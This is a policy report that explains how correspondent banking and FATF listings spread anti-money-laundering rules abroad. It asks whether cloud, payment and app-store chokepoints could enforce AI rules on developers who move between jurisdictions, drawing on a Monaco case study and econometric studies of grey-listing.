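# Correspondent Banking as a Template for Enforcing AI Rules Through Cloud, Payment and App-Store Chokepoints

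## How correspondent banking works, and what AI services depend on

In correspondent banking, one bank (the correspondent) holds an account for a bank in another country (the respondent) and makes payments on its behalf. Rice and von Peter (2020) recount in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* that the Venetian Senate saw banks as essential to foreign trade in the fourteenth century, and that an international network of correspondents began to form in the late 1800s. Most cross-border payments still go through that network, including those for trade and investment and the money that migrants send home.

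Governments also use correspondent banking to spread their rules abroad. A large correspondent must answer to its own regulator for dirty money that passes through its accounts, so it questions its respondent banks and drops those it does not trust. A rule that a few governments agree on can therefore reach banks almost everywhere. AI regulators face a problem that looks similar, because a developer who dislikes one country's rules can move to another and keep serving the same users over the internet. But the developer still needs cloud providers, payment networks and app stores. These are possible chokepoints, meaning services that many others need and few supply. Whether the firms that run them could check or exclude developers on a regulator's behalf, as banks do, depends a good deal on how these systems work.

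### One payment, step by step

Suppose a small importer in Port Moresby, the capital of Papua New Guinea, buys water pumps from a Malaysian manufacturer for $20,000. This example uses invented companies and fees but follows the usual steps. Neither company is American, but the invoice is in dollars, as is often the case in international trade. The importer keeps its money in kina, the local currency, at a local bank.

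The importer's bank cannot deliver dollars to Malaysia by itself. As Rice and von Peter explain, most payment systems are domestic and handle a single currency, and the main systems for settling dollars between banks are in the United States. So the importer's bank keeps a dollar account at a large New York bank, its correspondent. It funds the account by buying dollars and by collecting foreign buyers' payments to local exporters. The manufacturer's bank in Malaysia also has a dollar account, at a second New York bank. The payment then runs as follows.

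1. The importer asks its bank to pay. The bank takes the kina equivalent of $20,000 from the importer's account, adds a fee of $25, and usually earns a margin on the exchange rate as well.
2. The bank sends its New York correspondent an instruction to take $20,000 from its dollar account and pay the manufacturer, whose bank and account number the message gives.
3. The correspondent checks the names against sanctions lists and takes the $20,000. It keeps $15 and sends $19,985 to the second New York bank through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, which large banks own.
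4. The second New York bank keeps $10, adds $19,975 to the Malaysian bank's dollar account, and sends a message announcing the credit.
5. The Malaysian bank keeps $10 and adds $19,965 to the manufacturer's account.

The manufacturer ends up $35 short, and the payment has cost $60 in fees before the exchange margin. One field in the payment message specifies who pays the fees, and the importer could have agreed to pay them all. The dollars have stayed in the United States, where the importer's bank now has a smaller balance in New York and the Malaysian bank has a larger one.

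Suppose the correspondent closes the account before step 2. The importer's bank still has its licence, its customers and its kina deposits, but it can no longer pay in dollars. It can't collect them either, because foreign buyers were paying local exporters through the same account. It can look for another correspondent. If it can't find one, it can open a dollar account with, say, an Australian bank that has its own correspondent in New York, which adds a link to the chain and another fee. The Australian bank also takes on a risk, because its New York correspondent may ask whose payments it is passing along.

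Long chains are normal. In 2018, Rice and von Peter counted about 9,800 "corridors", or country-to-country links that carried payment messages, which was less than a quarter of the number possible. They found that complete loss of access was rare, even though the number of active correspondents had fallen by a fifth since 2011. But a bank that finds no chain at all is cut off from the dollar system, and importers that use it must find suppliers who accept another currency.

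### SWIFT and the messages

The instructions in this example would most likely travel over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. SWIFT is a messaging system and holds no accounts or money. It gives each bank an address and a secure, standard way to send instructions, and balances change only when the banks at either end act on them. Rice and von Peter distinguish between the MT103 message, for a customer's payment, and the MT202, for a transfer between banks. Banks have since moved to a newer format, ISO 20022, which has more room for details of the payer and the payee.

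The difference between message and money is clearest in what bankers call the cover method. The importer's bank sends the MT103 straight to the manufacturer's bank in Malaysia, although neither bank has an account with the other, and sends a separate MT202 to New York to move the dollars. This makes it harder to enforce a rule in New York, because a correspondent can check only the names it receives. The MT202 originally left out the importer and the manufacturer, but in 2009 banks introduced a version that includes them.

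There are therefore two ways to shut a bank out. If SWIFT disconnects it, the bank keeps its accounts abroad, but using them becomes slow and clumsy because it has to send instructions some other way. If its correspondents close those accounts, it can still send messages, but there are no accounts left to debit. Rules against money laundering work mainly through the threat of closed accounts.

### FATF and its two lists

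A correspondent assessing the risk of a bank in Port Moresby will look at, among other things, two public lists from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that the G7 governments founded in 1989 and that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its standards, the FATF Recommendations, do not have the force of a treaty, but governments far beyond its membership have committed to them. FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its Global Network, which includes regional bodies modelled on FATF. Assessors from other countries and bodies review each country's laws and practice in a mutual evaluation, and a bad result can put the country on one of the lists. The lists can change three times a year, at the end of FATF's plenary meetings in February, June and October.

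The black list, formally "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The plenary that ended on 30 October 2026 left it unchanged, according to a notice to US banks from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which appears in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF calls on all countries to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and these can go as far as ending correspondent relationships. For Myanmar it asks only for enhanced due diligence, meaning closer questions about customers and their money and closer monitoring of their transactions.

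The grey list, "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring", is for countries that have promised to fix weaknesses in their systems by agreed dates. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions on 19 June. The October plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Neither the FinCEN notice nor Europa Press' *El GAFI saca a RDC, Costa de Marfil, Bulgaria y Mónaco* (2026) reports any additions, which leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, reported for Reuters that FATF had put Vietnam on notice over the slow pace of its reforms.

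On paper, a grey listing requires very little of banks. FATF (2026) does not call for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries, and its standards do not envisage de-risking, which means dropping or refusing whole classes of customers instead of judging each one. FATF encourages governments to consider the listing in their risk analysis. British law moved closer to that position on 30 June 2026. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that a country's listing now obliges British firms to apply enhanced checks only if the country is on the black list, though firms must still apply them wherever they judge the risk to be high.

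Papua New Guinea joined FATF's grey list in February 2026, so the pump importer's bank is in this position. FATF has not told the New York correspondent to take any action against that bank. But the correspondent earned $15 on the payment, and if the listing leads its compliance staff to spend an extra hour on that bank's file, the account may not be worth keeping.

### What a networked AI service depends on

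Suppose the importer is replaced by an AI company of a dozen people that sells a tutoring chatbot by monthly subscription to families in many countries. The chatbot is a networked AI service, meaning that users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface and do not run it on their own machines. Several suppliers stand between the chips that run the chatbot and its users, and the company has a different kind of relationship with each.

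| Layer | What it supplies | The firm's tie to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialised processors do the calculations that train a model and later run it. | A purchase, sometimes under an export licence, or none if the firm rents |
| Data centre | The building provides the power, cooling and fast connections that large numbers of chips need. | A lease, or none if the firm rents through a cloud provider |
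| Cloud account | A provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google rents out computing by the hour. | An account under the provider's terms |
| Model host | The host stores a model's parameters and runs the model on request, often for firms that did not build it. | An account and an access key |
| Domain and login | A registrar supplies the web address, and a login service confirms who is signing in. | A renewable registration and a developer account |
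| Card payments | Networks such as Visa and Mastercard, working through banks and payment processors, collect the subscriptions. | A merchant account |
| App store | Apple's or Google's store puts the app on phones and delivers its updates. | A developer account and a listing |
| User | The user supplies the questions and the revenue. | A subscription |

From the cloud account up to the app store, the firm relies on accounts and registrations that a supplier can end, much as the New York bank could close its respondent's account. This is the best reason to take the comparison seriously. It is weaker for chips, because a seller can refuse the next order but has no account to close on chips already in a customer's racks. Card payments connect the two systems directly, because subscription money from abroad has to move between banks across borders.

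The comparison is weaker in other respects. The importer's bank needed only a dollar balance, and nearly every chain of dollar accounts ends at a bank in the United States. The tutoring firm needs several services but can do without some of them. It can offer a website instead of an app, send invoices instead of charging cards, or buy servers instead of using the cloud. If it builds on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, some of its users could run that model themselves without going through any firm. Bank customers can't bypass banks in this way if they want ordinary bank dollars.

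### Three kinds of jurisdiction shopping

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to incorporate, host or train in order to fall under weaker rules. An AI company may do any one of these without the others.

The tutoring firm can change where it is incorporated by setting up a parent company in a lenient country and transferring the business to it, while its staff and servers stay where they were. This may change which government licenses the company and which regulator can demand its records or fine it. Because the change is mostly paperwork, it is usually the cheapest of the three, though the old home country may keep some authority over staff and offices that remain there.

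An AI firm can avoid rules that apply to development itself, such as a duty to report large training runs or limits on training data, by training its model in another country. It can rent a data centre there for the weeks or months that training takes, then copy the model back as a file. Training needs many chips in one place, which narrows the choice of country, but the firm has to do this only once per model.

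A firm can serve all its users from servers in a lenient country, out of reach of an order to a data centre at home. Distance matters little for a chatbot, since a signal crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second and the model often needs several seconds to write its answer. Unlike training abroad, though, serving users from abroad requires foreign servers for as long as the service runs.

A rule that applies only to companies registered in a country fails when a company registers elsewhere, and a rule on training runs or servers fails when those move abroad. A rule tied to the users still applies after all three moves, because the families with the tutoring app are still in the country. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way, since it covers providers outside the EU who put their systems on the EU market. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach, the effect of one state's rules on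 conduct in another. Such a rule is easier to write than to enforce. If the firm has no staff, money or servers in the users' country, the regulator there has nobody to fine and has to turn to whoever still connects the firm to its users.

Regulators faced the same difficulty with the bank in Port Moresby, but its account in New York gave them leverage over it. Can the threat of losing a cloud account, a merchant account or a place in an app store put the same kind of pressure on an AI developer and on the government that shelters it?

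## Passing a rule from an international body to a foreign bank

FATF has no authority to inspect or fine the bank in Port Moresby, or to give orders to the New York correspondent. Its standards reach both banks through a series of decisions by FATF, governments, regulators and the correspondent. Few of these decisions are legally binding.

| Stage | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | FATF's members, by consensus | Advisory, though governments have committed to it |
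| Mutual evaluation | Officials from other countries, then the plenary of FATF or a regional body | Advisory, but bad ratings lead to a review |
| Referral and action plan | FATF's review group, with the country concerned | A political promise by the country |
| Listing | FATF's plenary, by consensus | Advisory |
| National notice | Each country's regulator or legislature | Anything from a reminder to a legal duty |
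| Questionnaire and risk score | The correspondent bank | The law requires a check and leaves the verdict to the bank |
| Closer checks or closure | The correspondent bank | Final in practice, since a respondent usually has no right to an account |
| New law | The respondent's government and parliament | Binding on the respondent |

### Recommendation, evaluation and review

FATF issued its first 40 Recommendations in 1990 and has revised them several times. Most are broad, and each country turns them into its own statutes. Recommendation 9, for instance, says only that bank secrecy laws should not obstruct the others. A bank that ignores a Recommendation breaks no law unless its country has made that Recommendation law.

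In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries, typically supervisors, lawyers and investigators, rate a country on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, they assess whether the country has the laws and powers that each of the 40 Recommendations describes. For effectiveness, they assess whether those laws produce results, such as convictions and confiscated assets, on 11 "Immediate Outcomes". A country can do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

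Poor marks send a country to FATF's International Co-operation Review Group. FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives four thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- 20 or more of the 40 technical ratings in the two lowest grades, "non-compliant" and "partially compliant";
- ratings in those two grades on three or more of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions;
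- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

FATF also reviews countries that stay out of the regional bodies or withhold their evaluation results. Any member or regional body can nominate a country over a specific risk, which leaves more room for judgement than the thresholds do.

A country that enters the process through a bad evaluation has a year to improve before FATF considers naming it publicly. FATF then gives priority to countries with large financial sectors. The example cut-off on the page is $5 billion in assets. In October 2024 FATF set the cut-off at $10 billion for its new round of evaluations and decided to leave out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. One of four regional Joint Groups reviews the country's progress and offers to meet its officials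 before the plenary. If the country has made too little progress, the group drafts an action plan in consultation with it (Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority, 2025). FATF asks for a high-level political commitment to the plan, and the plenary decides whether to list the country.

From then on the country reports its progress up to three times a year. Once FATF finds the plan substantially complete, it sends a team to check that the reforms are real, and a successful visit leads to removal from the list. FATF can move a country that stalls to the black list, as it did with Myanmar in October 2022, a year after the deadlines in its action plan had passed with most of the work undone. FATF says its public statements are meant both to warn others and to put pressure on the country.

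### Notice, questionnaire and score

National supervisors pass the lists on to the firms they regulate, mostly as reminders. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs told firms about the June 2024 changes four weeks after the plenary. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased* (2026) encourages firms to consider a grey listing in their risk assessments. *International cooperation*, from the Finnish supervisor FIN-FSA, also passes on FATF's warning against de-risking and its call on countries to close any branches of North Korean banks.

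The European Union turns the advice into law. According to the Government of Monaco's *The coordination and follow up committee for the national strategy*, the European Commission systematically adds grey-listed countries to the EU's own list of high-risk countries. It uses a delegated regulation, which the European Parliament and the member states can block during a scrutiny period. Once the regulation is in force, banks in the EU must apply enhanced checks to business involving the listed countries, although FATF did not ask for them. *Major milestone for Monaco as European Commission moves to lift money laundering* (Povey, 2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 the Commission announced that it would add Papua New Guinea, Iraq and Kuwait. If the regulation passes, a European bank that holds an account for the bank in Port Moresby will have to make those checks, while the New York bank can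 still decide how much checking the risk deserves.

Two Recommendations describe what correspondents should do, and most financial centres have written them into law. Under FATF's Recommendation 13, on correspondent banking, a bank should do the following before it opens an account for a foreign bank:

1. learn what business the respondent does, and use public information to judge its reputation and the quality of its supervision, including any past investigation or penalty;
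2. assess the respondent's own controls against money laundering;
3. get approval from senior management;
4. make clear which bank is responsible for which checks.

If the respondent's customers can use the account directly, the correspondent should also be satisfied that the respondent has checked them and can supply the details on request. The Recommendation bars accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence or supervised parent. It leaves the investigation of the pump importer to the bank in Port Moresby and requires the New York bank to judge whether that bank does it properly.

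Under Recommendation 19, which covers higher-risk countries, each country should require its banks to apply enhanced due diligence to customers and banks from any country for which FATF calls for it. Each country should also be able to impose countermeasures, such as making its banks review, change or end correspondent relationships, whether or not FATF calls for them. FATF makes these calls only for countries on its black list, so Recommendation 19 requires nothing extra for grey-listed countries. A grey listing still affects correspondent banks through Recommendation 13, because it is public evidence about the quality of the respondent bank's supervision.

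Correspondent banks do much of their checking with a standard questionnaire published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. It has more than a hundred questions about the respondent bank's ownership, customers, products, staff training, sanctions screening and audits. The correspondent combines the answers with its view of the respondent's country to produce a risk score. Banks design their own scoring methods and rarely publish them, but invented figures can show how a listing affects the score.

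Suppose the New York bank marks each respondent from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) on country, customers and controls, weighted 40%, 30% and 30%. Before February 2026, the bank in Port Moresby has marks of 3, 3 and 2, for a score of 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. Then FATF lists Papua New Guinea, and the New York bank raises the country mark to 5. The score rises to 3.5, the threshold for the New York bank's high-risk category, although nothing about the respondent itself has changed.

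The new category brings a full review every year, a senior manager's signature and closer monitoring of payments. Suppose the respondent sends 400 payments a year and the correspondent earns $15 on each, for a total of $6,000. At $120 an hour for staff time, an ordinary file takes 20 hours a year and costs $2,400, while a high-risk file takes 60 hours and costs $7,200. An account that made $3,600 a year now loses $1,200, so the correspondent can raise its fees, accept the loss for the sake of other business, or close the account.

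The bank in Port Moresby can improve its answers to the questionnaire, but only its government can improve the country's mark, by completing the action plan. Local banks therefore gain a reason to lobby for laws they might otherwise have resisted. How much business a listed country loses is an empirical question, but a government may act on the fear of losing it.

### Monaco, from evaluation to removal

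Monaco went through every stage, including removal from the FATF grey list. It is a rich microstate whose economy relies on banking and wealth management for foreigners, so it had a good deal to lose. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's body for anti-money-laundering evaluations, criticised Monaco's supervision, investigations and prosecutions, and pointed to few convictions for money laundering and even fewer confiscations, according to the summary in *Monaco exits FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026). The dates below come mainly from FATF's *Monaco* and NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026).

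| Date | Step | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February to 4 March 2022 | Assessors visit Monaco | |
| December 2022 | MONEYVAL adopts its report, which appears on 31 January 2023 | 9 months |
| 28 June 2024 | FATF puts Monaco on the grey list with a six-point action plan | 18 months |
| June 2025 | First progress report | 12 months |
| October 2025 | Second progress report | 4 months |
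| February 2026 | Third progress report | 4 months |
| 19 June 2026 | Fourth progress report; FATF finds the plan substantially complete | 4 months |
| 30 October 2026 | FATF removes Monaco after a visit | 4 months |

Monaco did much of its law-making before the listing. In 2023 it set up a national committee to coordinate the work and a new regulator, the Autorité Monégasque de Sécurité Financière (AMSF), which combined financial intelligence, supervision and sanctions. By June 2024 it had passed nine new laws. FATF acknowledged this progress and listed Monaco anyway, with six demands that FATF set out in its statement of 28 June 2024. Monaco had to:

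1. understand better the laundering of money from income tax fraud committed abroad;
2. ask other countries more often to trace and seize criminal assets;
3. punish firms more firmly for breaches of the rules, including those on declaring a company's real owners;
4. finish staffing its financial intelligence unit and get better and faster reports of suspicious transactions;
5. speed up its courts, add investigating judges and prosecutors, and impose sentences that deter money laundering;
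6. seize more property suspected of coming from crime.

Almost all of these concern the use of powers. Monaco's written law improved quickly. In December 2024 MONEYVAL raised its marks on 15 Recommendations, which left it compliant or largely compliant with 39 of the 40, as NEWS.MC reported. Monaco still stayed on the list for another 22 months, because passing statutes was not enough to satisfy FATF.

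The results FATF wanted took longer. According to NEWS.MC, the regulator's staff grew from about 20 to nearly 80 over four years, and Monaco recruited more magistrates to the prosecutor's office. The AMSF fined UBS €6 million in 2026 and another bank €1 million. NEWS.MC also reports that Monaco missed the original 18-month deadline of January 2026. Monaco Life's *Financial watchdog recognises Monaco improvements but calls for sanctions boost* reported that in February 2026 FATF still wanted better use of sanctions and urged Monaco to finish as soon as possible. By June FATF was satisfied on all six points. The visit that followed was to establish that reform "has begun and is being sustained", as quoted in Tanti (2026), *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*. When FATF's president, Giles Thomson, announced Monaco's removal from the grey list in October, he singled out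 the rise in seizures.

It's hard to say how much of this the listing caused. The new regulator and the nine laws came before it, after a critical evaluation and under the threat of being listed, and part of the growth in staff must date from the same period. The fines and the last improvements in sanctions came after the listing, while FATF was checking progress every four months. This sequence is consistent with the threat leading to laws and the listing leading to enforcement, but it's impossible to tell from one country what would have happened without either.

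These accounts do not report that Monaco's banks lost their correspondents either. NEWS.MC describes the effect on most residents as extra paperwork, because foreign banks asked more questions about the source of funds, which could slow account openings, property purchases and corporate deals. Monaco's clients are wealthy, and a correspondent earns enough from their business to pay for the extra checks, but it does not earn enough from the bank in Port Moresby to do the same.

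The Commission added Monaco to the EU's own list in June 2025, and Parliament and the member states had up to two months to object, as The Brussels Times' *Money laundering* reported. The listing took effect on 5 August 2025, 13 months after FATF's. FATF took Monaco off its grey list on 30 October 2026, but *Monaco celebrates FATF grey list exit, but EU restrictions remain. Why?* (Tanti, 2026) explained that this changed nothing in EU law. The Commission announced on 7 December that it would remove Monaco from the EU list, but European banks must continue making enhanced checks until the scrutiny period ends and the regulation takes effect, 20 days after publication.

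### The American route

The United States can act without any of these stages. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, lets the Treasury name a foreign country, a single foreign bank, a type of account or a class of transactions as a "primary money laundering concern". FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, makes the finding on "reasonable grounds" after consulting other departments. It can then choose among five special measures. Four require US banks to keep records or collect information about accounts and the people behind them. The fifth forbids US banks to hold correspondent accounts for the target, or sets conditions on such accounts. FinCEN can impose the fifth only by regulation, after publishing a proposal and taking comments. A final ban applies to all US banks and usually also requires them to watch for the target's payments arriving through another foreign bank's account.

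FinCEN used this power on 13 February 2018 against ABLV Bank, Latvia's third-largest lender, which had assets of more than €3.5 billion. It alleged that money laundering was a pillar of the bank's business and that some of the transactions involved parties connected to North Korea's weapons programmes. ABLV denied the allegations. FinCEN had only proposed a ban, which was open for comment for 60 days, but depositors withdrew about €600 million within days and the bank lost its access to dollars. On 19 February the European Central Bank, which supervised ABLV directly, had the Latvian regulator freeze ABLV's payments. The ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail on 23 February, and its shareholders voted to wind it up on 26 February. In April, Latvia's parliament barred banks from serving certain kinds of shell company.

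A foreign bank can fight such a case. FBME Bank, which was licensed in Tanzania and did most of its business in Cyprus, won a court order in 2015 that delayed the ban against it. But Cyprus had taken over the bank's branch there within days of the original finding in 2014, so suing did not save the business. A federal judge upheld a revised rule in April 2017, and Tanzania revoked the bank's licence the following month.

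Section 311 has a clear advantage over a FATF listing because it can target a single bank, whereas the grey list marks every bank in the country, including honest ones. It also has drawbacks. Unlike Monaco, ABLV had no year of observation and no agreed plan to complete, and one government made the decision, partly on evidence that it kept secret. Washington also applies the ban to whole countries, barring US banks from holding correspondent accounts for banks in Iran or North Korea. GRC Report's *FATF Shifts Risk Designations While High-Risk Jurisdictions Hold Steady* notes that the American restrictions go well beyond FATF's.

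Section 319(b) of the same Act lets the Treasury or the Attorney General subpoena any foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States and demand records kept abroad. The foreign bank must appoint an agent in the United States to receive these subpoenas. If the bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena in court, the government can notify the bank's US correspondent, which has ten business days to close the account or face daily fines. The subpoena originally covered records related to the correspondent account. Since January 2021 it can cover any account at the foreign bank if the records bear on certain US investigations, and a conflict with the secrecy law of the bank's home country is not enough by itself to defeat it.

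The power applies even to a bank with no office in the United States. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day on three Chinese banks for refusing to hand over records about a Hong Kong company that prosecutors suspected of moving money for North Korea. One of the banks had no US branch, and American jurisdiction over it rested on its correspondent accounts.

Penalties for banks that break US law reinforce both sections. On 30 June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed to plead guilty and pay $8.97 billion. Between 2004 and 2012 it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under US sanctions, in part by leaving their names out of payment messages. New York's financial regulator also suspended the bank's right to clear dollars through its New York branch for a year, from January 2015, in the lines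 of business most involved. A full suspension would have affected BNP Paribas the way losing a correspondent affects a small bank.

BNP Paribas broke sanctions law, which is separate from the rules on money laundering. HSBC's case, from December 2012, is closer to the work of a correspondent bank. Until 2009, its American arm gave Mexico its lowest risk rating despite plain evidence of drug money there, and so failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's own Mexican bank. HSBC paid $1.9 billion. Compliance staff who rate a country's risk today know that regulators may later question a low rating.

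### Four features behind the chain's reach

A comparable scheme for AI would need its own version of four things, or a substitute for them.

The agreed standard comes first because it lets everyone else build on each other's work. Assessors, governments and correspondents all refer to the same 40 Recommendations, so one evaluation can serve thousands of banks that could never study Monaco's courts themselves. A listed government also knows what it must do to get off the list, something ABLV never knew. The standard took time to build. FATF began with few members and a narrow focus on drug money, and most other countries committed to its Recommendations later.

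A government finds it harder to dismiss a bad report as foreign interference when the assessors are peers who can expect similar reviews of their own countries. FATF also grey-lists its own members. Türkiye was on the list until June 2024 and South Africa until October 2025, and both had been members for years. Scholars disagree about how much of FATF's influence comes from persuasion among officials who keep meeting and reviewing one another, and how much comes from the fear of losing business. Monaco's record is consistent with both explanations.

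Enforcement was affordable because there were few large correspondents. Only a few dozen banks take part directly in the CHIPS payment system, and American regulators have staff who continuously examine the biggest of them. Regulators can hold a few banks in New York responsible for the accounts they keep, and those banks extend the checks to banks abroad at their own expense, so regulators do not have to find or inspect the banks in Port Moresby.

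Heavy penalties made the banks take advisory lists seriously. The Port Moresby account brings the New York bank $6,000 a year before costs, and BNP Paribas's penalty equaled almost 1.5 million years of those fees. But a correspondent is penalized only for keeping a bad respondent, which can lead to a fine, a guilty plea and the loss of its right to clear dollars. If it drops an honest respondent, it loses a little revenue and will rarely have to explain why.

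## Checking whether a listing puts pressure on a country

FATF lists a country to get its government to act. The usual explanation of why governments respond is that foreign banks and investors pull back, and the government changes its laws to win them back. That explanation mixes three questions: whether a listing reduces the money coming into a country, whether it changes the country's laws, and whether it reduces money laundering. The answers can differ. A government that expects to lose money may change its laws even if no bank would have left, and a country can pass every law FATF asks for without reducing money laundering much. Researchers have mostly studied the effect on money coming into the country, and they disagree about it.

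### Market enforcement

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls the financial explanation market enforcement. FATF publishes its judgement of a country and leaves the punishment to banks and investors, who restrict the country's access to capital to protect themselves. This works only if banks regard the organisation behind the list as a credible judge of governments and the countries it judges are competing for capital. Banks then use the list both to assess a country's risk and to guess how other banks will behave. A bank that expects its competitors to leave has another reason to leave.

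The cost of checking customers gives banks a motive to close accounts. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites a British bank's estimate that enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account that normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. That is a steeper rise than the one in the invented Port Moresby example, which turned the account's profit into a loss. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) found that the risk of laundering raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. That fits Morse's account, since fear of a regulator makes a risky customer expensive, but Stebunovs was not studying the lists.

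Morse tested the theory on bank data from 2010 to 2015. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) summarises the result as a 15 to 16% fall in bank inflows after a listing. Earlier researchers had mostly found small effects or none.

### Counting payments

Collin and colleagues used SWIFT's monthly counts of MT103 messages, which carry customers' payments, from January 2004 to August 2014. They compared each country's count while it was on the list with its normal level, after removing the country's long-term trend and monthly changes common to all countries. Listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments, but the number they sent showed no consistent change. So the pump importer in Port Moresby could still pay its supplier, but exporters there could expect fewer payments from foreign buyers.

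Two of the team's preregistered predictions failed. The team expected payments to fall in both directions, because a bank that loses its correspondent can neither send nor receive. It also expected the largest falls in payments from countries with strict regulators, whose banks have the most to fear. Instead, payments from countries with weak rules were more likely to decline. This fits poorly with market enforcement, although the data are poor on this point. A payment that passes through a third country usually appears as two separate messages, which hides the original sender. The counts also omit the amounts transferred.

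The message counts do show a real cut-off. For Iran and North Korea, which were under sanctions as well as on the black list, incoming messages fell by about a third and outgoing messages by about a quarter, after allowing for trends.

### Measuring capital

Kida and Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied capital instead of payments, using quarterly figures for emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because of gaps in the data, their main calculation covered 81 countries, 28 of which had been listed.

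The researchers' main difficulty was deciding which other influences on capital flows to account for, such as US interest rates, commodity prices, exchange rates and credit ratings. Including squares, changes and combinations of these, there were 2,842 candidate variables. They used lasso, a technique that discards variables that add little to a prediction, once to find variables that predict capital inflows and once to find variables that predict a listing. The final calculation included every variable chosen either time. A falling credit rating, for example, might drive investors away and also go along with a listing. If the calculation left the rating out, it would attribute the rating's effect to the listing.

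On average, capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP in the quarters around a listing. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6% of GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $8 billion, 7.6% is about $600 million, with a margin of error from roughly $370 million to $840 million. Only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly fall in inflows during the 2008 financial crisis.

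The estimate is surprisingly large for a notice that requires so little of banks, and there are reasons to doubt it. Quarters around a listing made up only about 0.7% of the observations. The estimate also varies with the window used, from 4.8% with one quarter on either side of the listing to 8.2% with four. Kida and Paetzold suggest that a wider window may capture investors who leave early or late, or other troubles at about the same time. Capital outflows rose a few quarters before the announcement, which suggests that some residents expected it. Inflows then recovered in a V shape, so the average should not be read as a permanent loss.

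### Two views of the listing date

The newest estimates are smaller. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, covers 86 countries from 2000 to 2024, 45 of which FATF had listed. Lagarda and Verastegui measured bank payments, capital flows and foreign-exchange transactions, and analyzed the listing date in two ways.

One design averages a country's flows over the quarters just before and just after a listing, up to three on each side. It compares that average with the level expected from the country's usual flows, world conditions and a set of control variables. Lagarda and Verastegui chose the controls by lasso, then repeated the exercise with a more flexible method that lets the variables interact. Because the average includes quarters before the announcement, it also reflects any early reaction by banks. Bank and capital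 inflows were an estimated 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP lower than expected.

The other design tests whether inflows change suddenly when a country is listed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's capital inflows were 6.0, 5.9, 5.8 and 5.7% of GDP in the four quarters before its listing. The trend predicts 5.6% for the quarter of the listing, so if the actual figure is 4.2%, the drop is 1.4 points. Anything that changes slowly, such as the quality of the courts or a long-standing bad reputation, is already in the trend and can't explain a sudden drop. This design therefore isolates the effect of publishing the decision and excludes anything banks did in anticipation. Lagarda and Verastegui found a drop of about 1.2 points in bank inflows and 1.4 in capital inflows. They then repeated the test 500 times with false listing dates, assigning each country to some other FATF meeting,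 and found changes close to zero.

The average is larger than the jump, which fits the idea that banks start pulling back before the announcement. When a country left the list, inflows jumped back by only 40 to 70% of the loss, which Lagarda and Verastegui attribute to the cost of rebuilding correspondent relationships. With the flexible method, bank inflows fell by about 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing countries and by 0.9% in advanced ones.

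The jump is less precise than it looks, because the data are quarterly and FATF's June meeting falls near the end of a quarter. Monaco, for example, joined the grey list on 28 June 2024, after nearly all of that quarter's money had already moved. Lagarda and Verastegui put the total cost, from lower inflows and higher outflows, at about 1% of annual GDP. Their conversion divides the quarterly percentages by roughly four, as if the shortfall lasted three months. If it lasted a year, the cost would be several times as high.

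### The "rational myth"

In 2024 two political scientists argued that the fear of the lists has little basis. Their paper began by rerunning Morse's model. Lagarda and Verastegui cite it as evidence of how much results depend on samples and definitions.

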